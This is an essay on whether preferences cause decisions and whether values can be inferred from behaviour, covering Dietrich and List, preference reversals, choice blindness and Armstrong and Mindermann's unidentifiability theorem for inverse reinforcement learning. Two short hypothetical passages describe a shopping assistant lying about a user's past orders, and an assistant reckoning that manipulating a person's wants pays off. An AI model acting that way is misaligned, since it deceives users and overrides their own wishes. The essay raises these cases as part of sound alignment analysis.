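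Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues for this from the role of beliefs. A choice between two sweets may reflect only which one someone would rather eat. But a student who enrols in law instead of music may love music more and believe she would never find work in it. To explain her choice, we need to know what she thinks each degree would lead to and how she evaluates those outcomes, both of which are distinct from the choice.

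Dietrich and List, who side with the mentalists, separate two claims that are both called revealed preference. One is that choices are the only evidence economists may use, and the other is that economists shouldn't believe in anything beyond choices. The first doesn't imply the second. An archaeologist's evidence is pots and pans, for example, but her theories are about the people who cooked with them. Dietrich and List argue that the best theories of choice all include something that plays the role of preferences, and that scientists normally believe in the things their best theories include unless they have reason to doubt the theories. Economists should therefore treat preferences as real, just as physicists treat electrons as real.

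This argument works against Gul and Pesendorfer but not against Worley. Dietrich and List use "preference" to mean whatever motivates an agent's actions, and Worley's inputs could do that without being a ranking.

Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen to show that the dispute matters in practice. A dinner guest who would take the biggest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. If the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples produces both choices, because he chooses the medium over the small in the first case and the small over the medium in the second. He might be ranking apples-in-company instead of apples, following a rule of politeness, or trying to win his host's approval. If these explanations predict the same choices, Gul and Pesendorfer have to treat them as one theory. Dietrich and List reply that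 the explanations attribute different mental processes to him, and that his honest answers to questions would differ depending on which one is true.

Worley is a behaviourist about preferences, but he agrees with the mentalists about values, since he wants to know which inputs moved the guest. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues against Dietrich and List that if mental states are defined by their roles, hypotheses about them collapse into hypotheses about which inputs lead an agent to which outputs. Worley is vulnerable to the same objection because his input definition is also functional. The two thermostats, one with a dial and one wired to 20 degrees, had the same problem. To avoid the collapse, he has to give some account of how the agent is built, which may be why he appeals to neuroscience.

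### Preferences that come from properties

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, keep preferences before choices but derive them from something earlier still. In their model, an agent forms her preferences by focusing on some properties of the options. The properties she focuses on are the motivationally salient ones, and the set of them, $M$, is her motivational state. She also has a weighing relation, written $\geq$ here, which compares combinations of properties. She ranks option $x$ at least as high as option $y$ when

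$$x \succcurlyeq_M y \iff \{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \geq \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}$$

Their example happens to be about cake. Four cakes differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. Suppose the agent's weighing relation puts sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. Her ranking of the cakes depends on what is salient to her:

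| Salient properties | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet and healthy, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither |
| Sweetness | The two sweet cakes tie for first |
| Health | The two healthy cakes tie for first |
| None | All four tie |

In Dietrich and List's example, a person thinking only of sweetness chooses a sweet, unhealthy cake over a healthy one that isn't sweet. If she also thinks of health, she chooses the healthy one. Her preference has changed, but her weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties, has not. Dietrich and List regard this relation as the stable fact about her.

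They prove that such a relation exists exactly when her preferences meet two conditions. She must be indifferent between options with the same salient properties. And her ranking of two options must stay the same when a property that neither of them has becomes salient, so if neither cake is gluten-free, starting to think about gluten can't change which one she prefers. (The proof assumes that for any two motivational states she could be in, she could also be in one where only the properties they share are salient.)

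Dietrich and List argue that each added assumption makes the model testable, although it can seem to fit any behaviour because one can always say that a different property became salient. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, there are only $2^3 = 8$ combinations of them, so the agent's ranking can have at most eight levels.

Salience also differs from information. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, the tempting properties of wine will become salient and reverse his preference. He doesn't expect to learn anything new about wine. A theory with fixed preferences would have to attribute the reversal to new information. It can't easily explain why the preference switches back when he leaves, because people don't usually forget what they know about wine when they leave a bar.

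The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that decision analysts already had a similar tool, multi-attribute utility theory, which represents each option as a list of properties and assigns utilities to the lists. So the idea that an agent's rankings come from what it cares about in the options is older than Worley's agenda.

In the notation used for the decision process, the weighing relation and the salient properties are candidates for $v$. Unlike Worley, Dietrich and List put a ranking between these inputs and the decision. But the ranking may play no part in causing the decision. The woman's brain could compare the salient properties of the two cakes in front of her and choose one without ranking all four. In that case, $\succcurlyeq_M$ would be an observer's summary of what she would choose. The formula is the same either way, so we can't tell from it which causal order is right.

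Dietrich and List offer a second reading of their model, which fits Worley's view less well. On this reading, the weighing relation is itself a preference over options as the agent perceives them. Someone who sees no difference between a café latte and a flat white is indifferent between them until she learns to tell them apart, but her deeper ranking of perceived drinks can stay the same throughout. That stable ranking would then be among the inputs to her decisions, so preferences would precede decisions after all. Dietrich and List leave it to psychologists to decide between the two readings.

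Robert Nozick's view of deliberation would rule out the second reading in many cases. He held that reasons get their weights during deliberation: "The process not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them." If he is right, Worley is right that no ranking exists before the decision, but the weights don't exist then either. ValuePilot's six numbers would have no counterpart in a person who is about to decide. How much she cares about fairness compared with orange juice would be partly an output of deciding, which is hard to reconcile with defining values as inputs.

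### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The views come apart when someone's decisions don't fit a single ranking. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students six pairs of bets. Each pair contained a safer bet and a long shot with nearly the same average payoff, such as these:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
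| Safer bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of the 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

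These bets were imaginary, so the students had little reason to be careful. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by paying people according to their answers. Those who chose the safer bet still priced the long shot higher about 70% of the time.

Take a student who chooses the safer bet, prices it at $3.80, and prices the long shot at $5. If her prices are honest, she is indifferent between each bet and its price, and she presumably prefers more money to less. Then

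$$\text{safer} \succ \text{long shot} \sim \$5 \succ \$3.80 \sim \text{safer}$$

and she prefers the safer bet to itself. No ranking of bets and sums of money fits all her answers.

Random error doesn't explain this well. AI researchers who infer preferences from behaviour usually allow for error with a model called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give as

$$P(c) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\bigr)$$

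Here $P(c)$ is the probability of choosing $c$, $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is its expected utility, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero, she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, she makes fewer mistakes. But for any positive $\beta$, she picks the option with the higher expected utility more often than the other. If the same utility function guided both choosing and pricing, people should usually set a higher price on the bet they usually choose. In a later experiment by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman, 71% of people chose the safer of two bets and 67% set a higher price on the riskier one.

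When people price a bet, they probably start from the amount they could win, because a price is also an amount of money, and don't adjust it enough for the odds. They pay more attention to the odds when they choose between bets. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most reversals to people overpricing the long shot.

A strict behaviourist would say the student has one ranking when she chooses and another when she prices, and that there is no further fact about which bet she really prefers. A mentalist who thinks rankings cause decisions can say she prefers the safer bet and got the price wrong, which fits the evidence of overpricing. He can also say she had no preference until someone asked her, but then her preference didn't cause her answer.

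Dietrich and List's model can explain both of the student's answers with a single stable weighing relation. Suppose the relevant properties are good odds, which only the safer bet has, and a big prize, which only the long shot has. She could weigh the odds above the prize and give both answers, provided that both properties are salient when she chooses but only the prize is salient when she prices. She could also weigh the prize above the odds and give the same answers, provided that only the odds are salient when she chooses and both properties are salient when she prices. So the model explains the reversal, but we can use it to infer what she values only if we already know what she was attending to.

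On Worley's account, the student's choices show one regularity and her prices show another, and the two don't conflict because neither is supposed to cause her decisions. What she values is whatever went into both decisions, presumably winning money and not losing it. But she gave the odds more weight in one task than in the other. Her values changed between the tasks if that weight is an input, but not if it is part of the process. The definition doesn't settle which it is, because it doesn't specify what counts as an input. Even on this account, a friend who wants to buy the student one of the bets still doesn't know which she would rather have.

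### When people notice what they have chosen

Worley conceded that his causal order is "not 100% true". Self-aware agents can observe their own preferences, and these observations can influence their later decisions. The woman in the café may come to think of herself as someone who always has the cake, and order it for that reason.

There is good evidence that people's beliefs about their past choices affect what they do next. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed immediately in only 13% of the 354 manipulated trials, and in at most 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected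 something. Many gave reasons that could only apply to the face in their hand, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had picked wore none.

Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. In a later study, people chose again from the same pairs. Receiving a face they had originally rejected made them more likely to choose it the second time.

Psychologists had long believed that genuine choices have a similar effect. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked 225 students to rate eight products, including a toaster and a desk lamp, then let each of them choose one of two to keep. When they rated everything again, they rated the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower, on average by well under a point each on an eight-point scale. Many similar experiments followed.

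In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this result would appear even if choosing didn't change how much people liked things. Suppose someone's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 4 for a lamp, but her ratings are slightly unreliable and she happens to give both a 5. Offered one of them, she takes the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be close to 6 and 4, so the toaster's rating rises by about a point and the lamp's falls by as much, though her liking for each was constant. Her choice revealed a difference in liking that her first ratings didn't show. When Chen and Risen had people rate things twice before choosing, the ratings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice.

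Researchers then designed experiments without this flaw. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010) told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed on a screen too briefly to see. The screen had shown only meaningless symbols, so the choice couldn't reflect what anyone liked. People still rated a destination higher after learning that they had "chosen" it, but not when a computer had made the choice for them. In 2021, Hadas Enisman and colleagues combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants in total. They found a modest but fairly secure effect, with ratings shifting by 0.4 standard deviations on average.

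These findings support Worley's concession, though not exactly as he stated it. He spoke of agents observing their preferences, which are regularities over many decisions, whereas the experiments manipulated beliefs about single choices. And the people with the wrong photograph weren't observing anything true about themselves. They had no tendency to pick that face, and only believed that they had picked it. It is therefore the belief about a choice that feeds back into later decisions, whether or not a matching pattern exists. If $b_t$ is what someone believes after her first $t$ decisions, including what she believes about those decisions, the next one is

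$$d_{t+1} = G(v, b_t, o, s)$$

This keeps the causal order intact, because each pattern comes after the decisions that make it up, and her belief about the pattern comes before the decisions it influences.

However, choosing may also change $v$. In the experiments after Brehm's, people reported liking the chosen item more. If those reports are accurate, past decisions alter one of the inputs that Worley calls values. The woman might like cake partly because she has ordered it so often. But people could instead infer that they like an item because they picked it, without enjoying it any more than before, and we can't distinguish these explanations from ratings alone. If the liking itself changes, values and decisions influence each other over time, and values come first only relative to a particular decision.

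### Preferences as a target for AI systems

If people's preferences shift with the question or with what they think they chose last time, it is unclear which ones a system built to satisfy preferences should satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this problem against what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, which combines four ideas: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that a system is aligned with one person when it satisfies that person's preferences, and that it is aligned with many people when it satisfies their combined preferences.

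They object that the third idea treats preferences as static, complete and independent of context and of other people. Once someone's preferences change or conflict across contexts, it isn't clear what being aligned with them would mean. The student with the two bets is a small example. Smart and colleagues likewise criticise current methods of fine-tuning language models for treating people's preferences as homogeneous and static. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds that preferences mix values with other signals indiscriminately, so a system that maximises engagement can't distinguish clicks that reflect what someone cares about from clicks that don't.

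Choice blindness suggests a further danger. If a shopping assistant wrongly told the woman that she usually orders cookies, she might order more of them. The assistant would then satisfy her preferences better than before, but it would have produced those preferences itself.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with Worley that preferences aren't basic. But while Worley wanted to align AI systems with the process that generates decisions, they want to align each system with standards appropriate to its role, such as those for a good general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still allow systems to learn reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

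A role standard would forbid the assistant to lie about past orders, even if lying made customers more satisfied. It would also be stable enough for developers to design the assistant around it. But people have to decide which standards to accept, and the framing of the question may affect those decisions too. The proposal depends on negotiation correcting for this effect better than asking individuals what they prefer does.

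### Revealed preference with the terms rearranged

Worley expected readers to object that he had merely rearranged the terms, or had given a more detailed version of revealed preference. He granted that this was partly true, but argued that he had separated things people usually confuse. For example, economists want preferences to describe what people do and also to satisfy conditions such as transitivity. If a preference is what generates decisions, it has to meet both requirements. If it is only a pattern, an observer can record that the student's choices and prices form a cycle without concluding that her decision process is broken, and can separately ask whether she would do better to avoid such cycles.

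This is an advantage over Gul and Pesendorfer, who see no need to consider what produces choices, but it is less clearly an advantage over Hausman. Hausman and Worley both believe that something in the mind causes choices, but they disagree about whether to call it a preference. Worley said he could probably be convinced to use "preferences" for the decision process itself if that caused less confusion.

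Whether preferences cause decisions is partly an empirical question. If a person stores a ranking and consults it, the ranking causes her decisions, whatever we call it. Preference reversals suggest that people don't have such a ranking for unfamiliar bets, but they may well have one for things they choose often, such as their usual coffees. Preferences therefore probably cause some decisions but not others, and psychologists would have to find out which.

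### Preferences and processes at different levels

Charlie Steiner raised a deeper objection. He argued that preferences and the decision process belong to different levels of description, so neither causally precedes the other. In his view, preferences are regular patterns that we use to model decisions at a slightly higher level of abstraction than the process. A commenter on one of Worley's earlier posts compared this to a computer running a video game. The movement of electric charge through the chips is in some sense the reason the computer is playing the game, but the two are the same event described in different ways, so the movement doesn't happen before the game.

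This is why Steiner objected to calling the inputs "values". In everyday use, that word belongs to the higher level, along with "preference" and "taste". An AI system meant to learn human values should learn them at that level, so he didn't think the agenda left a neuroscience problem to solve.

Dietrich and List independently support this in their reply to economists who hope to replace talk of preferences with talk of brains. They accept that a person's mind depends entirely on physical facts, but deny that the best explanation of her behaviour must therefore be physical. If a cat comes into the kitchen when its owner is preparing food, we could try to trace the nerve signals from its nose to its legs, or we could say that it wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. The second explanation is simpler and predicts more. If the owner lets the cat smell food in the living room,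 we know it will go there, which nobody could work out from its neurons. Brain evidence can still help to choose between two psychological theories.

Worley replied that Steiner was probably right about the levels and that he himself may have claimed too much. He withdrew the suggestion that only neuroscience remained. He wrote that what happens at higher levels is meaningful but isn't sufficient without an account of how neurons generate it.

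With this concession, Worley can no longer say that preferences in general come causally after decisions. If the cat's desire to eat explains why it came into the kitchen, then a higher-level state can cause behaviour, and some preferences may be such states. He can still say that a pattern in someone's decisions didn't cause those same decisions, and he can still deny that every decision comes from a stored ranking. This denial is a claim about how minds work, and the reversals support it.

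The input definition can survive too, if the inputs are described at the same level as preferences. Health and sweetness in Dietrich and List's model are inputs of this kind, and they are also what the woman would mention if someone asked why she chose that cake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers try to learn evaluative concepts as "input features" to decision-making. Values would then come before decisions and patterns of choice after them, all described in the same vocabulary. But accepting this version means giving up the claim that values are valence signals, and also Worley's hope that neuroscientists could locate a person's values in her brain without first interpreting what she cares about.

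## Why complete knowledge of behaviour does not fix the values

People infer each other's values from behaviour all the time. A friend who has watched the woman in the café for years would say with some confidence that she likes sweet things. Worley objected that nobody can do this without normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved an exact version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Without such assumptions, an observer could know what she would do in every possible situation and still be unable to work out what she values.

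### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann divide whatever produces a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, her complete rule for what to do:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

A person's policy $\pi$ can be decomposed into a reward function and a planner, which contains all her cleverness, biases and mistakes. Any such pair that produces $\pi$ is a decomposition of it. Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning usually fix the planner beforehand, for example by assuming that she picks better actions more often than worse ones, and then look for a reward function that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without knowing either the planner or the reward function.

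In terms of the input definition, the planner is the decision process and the reward function is the person's values. The match is imperfect because beliefs are a separate input in $d = G(v, b, o, s)$, while a planner takes only a reward function. False beliefs must therefore be treated as part of the planner, along with the other sources of error. If the driver wrongly believes the bridge is closed, she has a planner that avoids the bridge. Making beliefs a separate input wouldn't help the observer, who would then have to infer $b$ as well.

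A reward function is also narrower than "stuff people care about", but the proof doesn't depend on values being numbers.

### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. Also, for every planner that can produce $\pi$, there is some reward function from which it does so.

The first part holds because a planner can return $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, so every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$. The second part is true by definition, because a planner can produce $\pi$ only if some reward function leads it to. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it means that a person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

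The observer is assumed to know the agent's whole policy already, so more watching cannot help. The policy covers situations that never come up, which removes the problem of latent preferences. It also covers what the agent would say if asked what she wants, because answering is an action too.

Suppose that the woman faces only two situations, morning and evening, and can order only coffee or tea. She orders coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. A friend would probably guess that she likes coffee better but wants to sleep at night. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other decompositions, which are available for any policy. They use a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest reward in the current state, an anti-greedy planner, which takes the one with the lowest, and an indifferent planner, which ignores the reward function and carries out the policy directly.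 The numbers below are the rewards:

| Planner | Morning coffee | Morning tea | Evening coffee | Evening tea | What she orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Coffee, then tea |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Coffee, then tea |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Coffee, then tea |

If she has the greedy planner, she wants exactly what she orders, so she never makes a mistake. If she has the anti-greedy planner, she always prefers the drink she didn't order. If she has the indifferent planner, she cares about neither drink and orders them anyway, like the thermostat that somebody wired to 20 degrees.

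We can show by counting how little the observer learns from behaviour here. If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, there are $2^4 = 16$ reward functions. There are four possible policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function, so there are $4^{16}$ planners. For any given reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners, $4^{15}$ or about a billion, assign it the policy of coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. If the observer starts out thinking all planners equally likely, whatever the person's reward function is, then learning the person's whole policy does not change the probability of any reward function.

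In general, the probability of the policy given a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and the observer can't calculate this without $P(p)$, the probability of each planner before any observation. Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities even when the agent is perfectly rational, but those are either harmless or disappear once the observer has seen the agent in enough environments. This one remains.

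### What an assistant stands to lose

An observer who only wants to predict her orders has no problem, since all three decompositions predict them perfectly. The trouble starts when an assistant has to act on her values. Its regret is the gap between the most reward that any policy could have earned her and what its own policy $\sigma$ earned:

$$\text{Reg}(\sigma, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\sigma}$$

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

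To see why, suppose the assistant orders her a single drink. Coffee is worth 1 to her and tea −1, or the reverse, and the assistant doesn't know which. Its maximum regret is 2, when it orders the drink she dislikes. If it orders coffee with probability $q$, its expected regret is $2 - 2q$ if she likes coffee and $2q$ if she likes tea. These add up to 2 for any $q$, so at least one of them must be 1 or more, which is half the maximum. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of exactly 1 in both cases, so no other method has a better worst case.

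Everitt and colleagues use the same pairing in their general proof about agents that learn from a reward signal that may be wrong. They match each possible true reward function with its mirror image, so that whatever an agent gains under one it loses under the other. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates a similar result with an agent that can be in one of two states and doesn't know which of them gives reward. In the worst case, no strategy does better than alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable reward.

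Even with this bound, the assistant's expected loss would be small if it had good reason to think the mirror image improbable, but it can't get that reason from her behaviour. If it acts confidently on a wrong guess, it loses the whole 2, which is worse than the coin toss. Copying her doesn't protect it either, because ordering coffee for her every morning is the worst thing it could do if the anti-greedy decomposition is correct.

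Her complete policy also includes what she does when someone manipulates her. If the shopping assistant's false report of her past orders gets her to switch to cookies, perhaps she now wants cookies and is choosing well, or perhaps she wants cake as much as ever and the assistant has led her to act against her own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both kinds of decomposition can fit the same behaviour. They add that even if an assistant considers a change in her wants very unlikely, it could still calculate that manipulation is worthwhile, because it can choose a new want that is easy to satisfy.

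### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data. The sequence 2, 4, 8, 16 could continue with 32 or with 7, but we expect 32 because "keep doubling" is a simpler rule than any that leads to 7. This preference for simpler explanations, called Occam's razor, usually lets us choose between theories despite results like this theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it does not rule out explanations of behaviour such as that a woman always orders the drink she dislikes.

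Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written $K$, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a million random letters have high complexity.

Someone with a program for any decomposition $(p, R)$ can turn it into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply $p$ to $R$. The policy is therefore never much more complex than a decomposition of it. Conversely, someone with a program for the policy can turn it into a program for the indifferent decomposition by adding an instruction to ignore the reward and setting every reward to zero. If these two additions have lengths $c_1$ and $c_2$, and $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner, then for every decomposition $(p, R)$ of her policy

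$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\leq\; K(\pi) + c_2 \;\leq\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy (everything they would do) is ten million bits long, and each addition to a program takes 200 bits. Then no decomposition can be more than 200 bits shorter than the policy's program, and the indifferent one is at most 200 bits longer. The greedy and anti-greedy decompositions are also close to the minimum, because their reward functions only check whether an action matches the policy.

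Reversing a decomposition causes a separate problem. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ does with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so every decomposition has a partner with the opposite values. This includes the sensible one. If the woman likes coffee, wants to sleep and mostly gets what she wants, then her behaviour fits just as well someone who hates coffee, wants to lie awake and has a remarkable talent for getting the opposite. A program that looks for the lowest number is no longer than one that looks for the highest, so simplicity can't separate the two.

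Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity, such as counting a program's running time as well as its length. This penalises the greedy decomposition, whose reward function has to run the policy once for every available action, but the indifferent decomposition runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't help, because each of the three decompositions has one part that is already as simple as possible.

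Others had suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This would exclude all three decompositions but allow mixtures of them. For instance, the planner could ignore the reward in the morning and be greedy in the evening, with a reward of 1 for evening tea and 0 for everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann saw no reason to expect the sensible decomposition to be simpler than such mixtures.

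### What is proved and what is argued

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the sensible decomposition and every other decomposition takes millions of characters. Occam's razor would then give the right answer, but only because the designer had put it into the language. For any two languages, the difference in length has a fixed limit, set by the length of a program that translates between them, but that limit can be as large as you like.

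Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results only for languages they call reasonable, in which steps such as applying a planner or adding a minus sign take few extra bits. The proofs depend mostly on this definition. There is no generally accepted account of which languages are reasonable, but these steps take only a line or two in most ordinary languages, so the restriction seems mild.

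They have proved that, within such languages, the three degenerate decompositions are among the simplest and the sensible decomposition is about as complex as its negative. They conjecture that the sensible decomposition is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they argue for this only informally. A proof would need an exact definition of "sensible", and anyone who had one would have nearly solved the original problem.

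The main argument is that a sensible decomposition contains information that the policy lacks. For example, the student's policy includes her bid for a keyboard, which her social security digits pushed up to $56. A sensible decomposition also has to specify how much of the $56 comes from the digits and how much from wanting a keyboard, and do the same for every other bias in every situation. The degenerate decompositions contain no such information, because in them she either never makes a mistake or makes one every time.

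People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If observers can divide the same behaviour into values and mistakes differently, the division must depend on something besides the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to make this division.

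These arguments don't show that the sensible decomposition is longer than the alternatives. It could be enormously complex and still be part of the shortest description of a person's behaviour, because the behaviour is too. If the person's brain actually pursues goals using a flawed planner, the shortest program for their policy may contain those goals and that planner. The program for the indifferent decomposition would then contain them as well, and be slightly longer. The long search for a simple method doesn't show much either. Physicists have yet to find a complete set of laws, but few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide to the laws of nature. Disagreement between observers may only mean that some of them are wrong.

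Whether the shortest description of a person contains a separate reward function is an empirical question. Hayden and Niv argue that brains don't compute values on a common scale by default, which is some reason to doubt that it does. If it does, the observer may need little more than the rule that people tend to go after what they want and not its opposite, which takes only one or two bits of information to add. If it doesn't, some wrong answers are still simpler than the right one even after adding that rule, and the observer needs many more assumptions.

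The simpler explanation may also be wrong in everyday cases. The accountant who praises giving but never gives might just want her friends to think well of her. That explanation is shorter than saying that she cares about the poor and then accounting for every occasion on which she kept her money. Someone who thinks she really does care has to reject the shorter explanation or find something else in her behaviour that it doesn't fit.

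### Watching the same person do many things

The theorem allows a planner to be any function, but a real person presumably plans in much the same way across tasks. A student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline will probably underestimate the next paper too. An observer who watched many tasks could therefore look for one fairly simple planner that explains them all, with a different reward function for each task. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) examined this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

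Shah and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that a person has the same biases in every task, since people's biases probably differ between tasks. Even this assumption doesn't rule out the opposite values. If someone picks the best action in every task, a planner that always picks the worst action explains her behaviour equally well when all the reward functions are negated. Shah and colleagues concluded that the observer needs a further assumption, such as that the person is close to optimal.

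In one set of experiments, researchers simulated agents that moved around small mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. They trained neural networks to infer the planner and the rewards together from 8,000 demonstrations. They first trained one network to imitate an optimal agent. A perfect planner pursuing the rewards this network inferred would have earned 86% of the maximum on average, compared with less than 3% for a network that skipped this step. But in mazes with the same rewards and different walls, the network that skipped the step correctly predicted 72% of an optimal agent's moves, while the other predicted 64%. It therefore predicted behaviour fairly well while learning almost nothing useful about what the agents were after, though these were simple simulated agents, not people.

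Observing how a person's behaviour changes as she gains experience does not fix her values either. The theorem covers learners, because a policy over states that include the past specifies how she would respond to every possible course of experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human feedback assumed a fixed policy, and studies people who are still learning. It still describes inverse reinforcement learning as underspecified, and treats a correct model of the person as instrumental in identifying her reward function.

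### Hume's gap between is and ought

Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of the philosopher David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. In their version, the person's behaviour is what is and her reward function is what ought to be. An observer can infer her reward function from her behaviour only by assuming something about the planner.

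The comparison fits the planner better than the reward function. A woman's desire for tea is a fact about her, and it doesn't follow that she ought to have any. An observer who thinks she wants coffee has made a factual mistake. But to call her evening coffee an error, the observer needs a standard for what she ought to have ordered given what she wants, and no list of her orders contains one.

Whether the gap between behaviour and values is an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" depends on what values are. If they are inputs with their own place in the brain, the missing information is factual, even if it is hard to obtain. If "value" and "mistake" are only ways for an observer to organise a person's behaviour, no further fact would settle what the person values, and the observer has to choose a standard.

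### What the input definition gains and does not gain

The input definition treats values as facts about the agent. Three hypothetical women, one for each row of the table, all order coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. A strict behaviourist would say that they have the same preferences. On the input definition, their values differ, because one gets what she wants, one gets the opposite, and one cares about neither drink. The definition therefore allows that someone could know everything about a person's behaviour and still be wrong about her values.

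Calling values inputs doesn't help an observer tell the three women apart, though. It gives the observer something more to find out but no new evidence about it. The proof works for any kind of input, since for any values $v$ there is a process that ignores them and produces the same decisions. The observer would need evidence other than behaviour, which is why Worley turned to neuroscience.

Even whether a person has any values depends on the boundary between process and inputs. The indifferent planner has the whole policy built into it, just as the process $G_v$ has a person's values built in. Without a principled boundary, "she wants what she orders" and "she has a fixed routine and wants nothing" could both describe the same brain.

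Yet people do judge what others value, and they often agree. Rohin Shah replied to Worley that he relies on much more than behaviour when he judges his friends' values. He also uses a general model of how humans work, drawn partly from theories such as evolutionary psychology and partly from imagining what he would do in their place. Armstrong and Mindermann explain the agreement similarly. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree about each other's values must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

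## What added assumptions allow an observer to infer

An observer can write down the assumptions people share when they judge each other's values, and work out how much can be inferred from each. Every assumption about the planner excludes some ways of decomposing a person's behaviour into a planner and values. The strongest assumptions exclude nearly all of them, but also mislead the observer most when they are false.

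### An agent that never makes a mistake

An observer might assume that the agent is optimal, meaning that she always takes the action that will earn her the most reward in the long run. This rules out the woman who always orders the drink she dislikes. It doesn't rule out a woman who cares about neither drink, because every order earns her the same reward and is therefore optimal.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out what remains in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). If $Q_R(s, a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then carrying on as usual, her policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

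$$Q_R(s, \pi(s)) \geq Q_R(s, a)$$

for every state and action. Each action she passes over gives the observer one such inequality, and any reward function that satisfies them all could be hers. Usually a large set of functions does, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy. They suggested choosing the function for which her actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but the margin is no evidence that the answer is right.

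*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the differences between reward functions that no experiment could detect from those that another experiment might. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes what an optimal agent does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for visiting four places are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward of zero everywhere also fits whatever the agent does in any experiment, so Amin and Singh only try to identify rewards that are not all equal.

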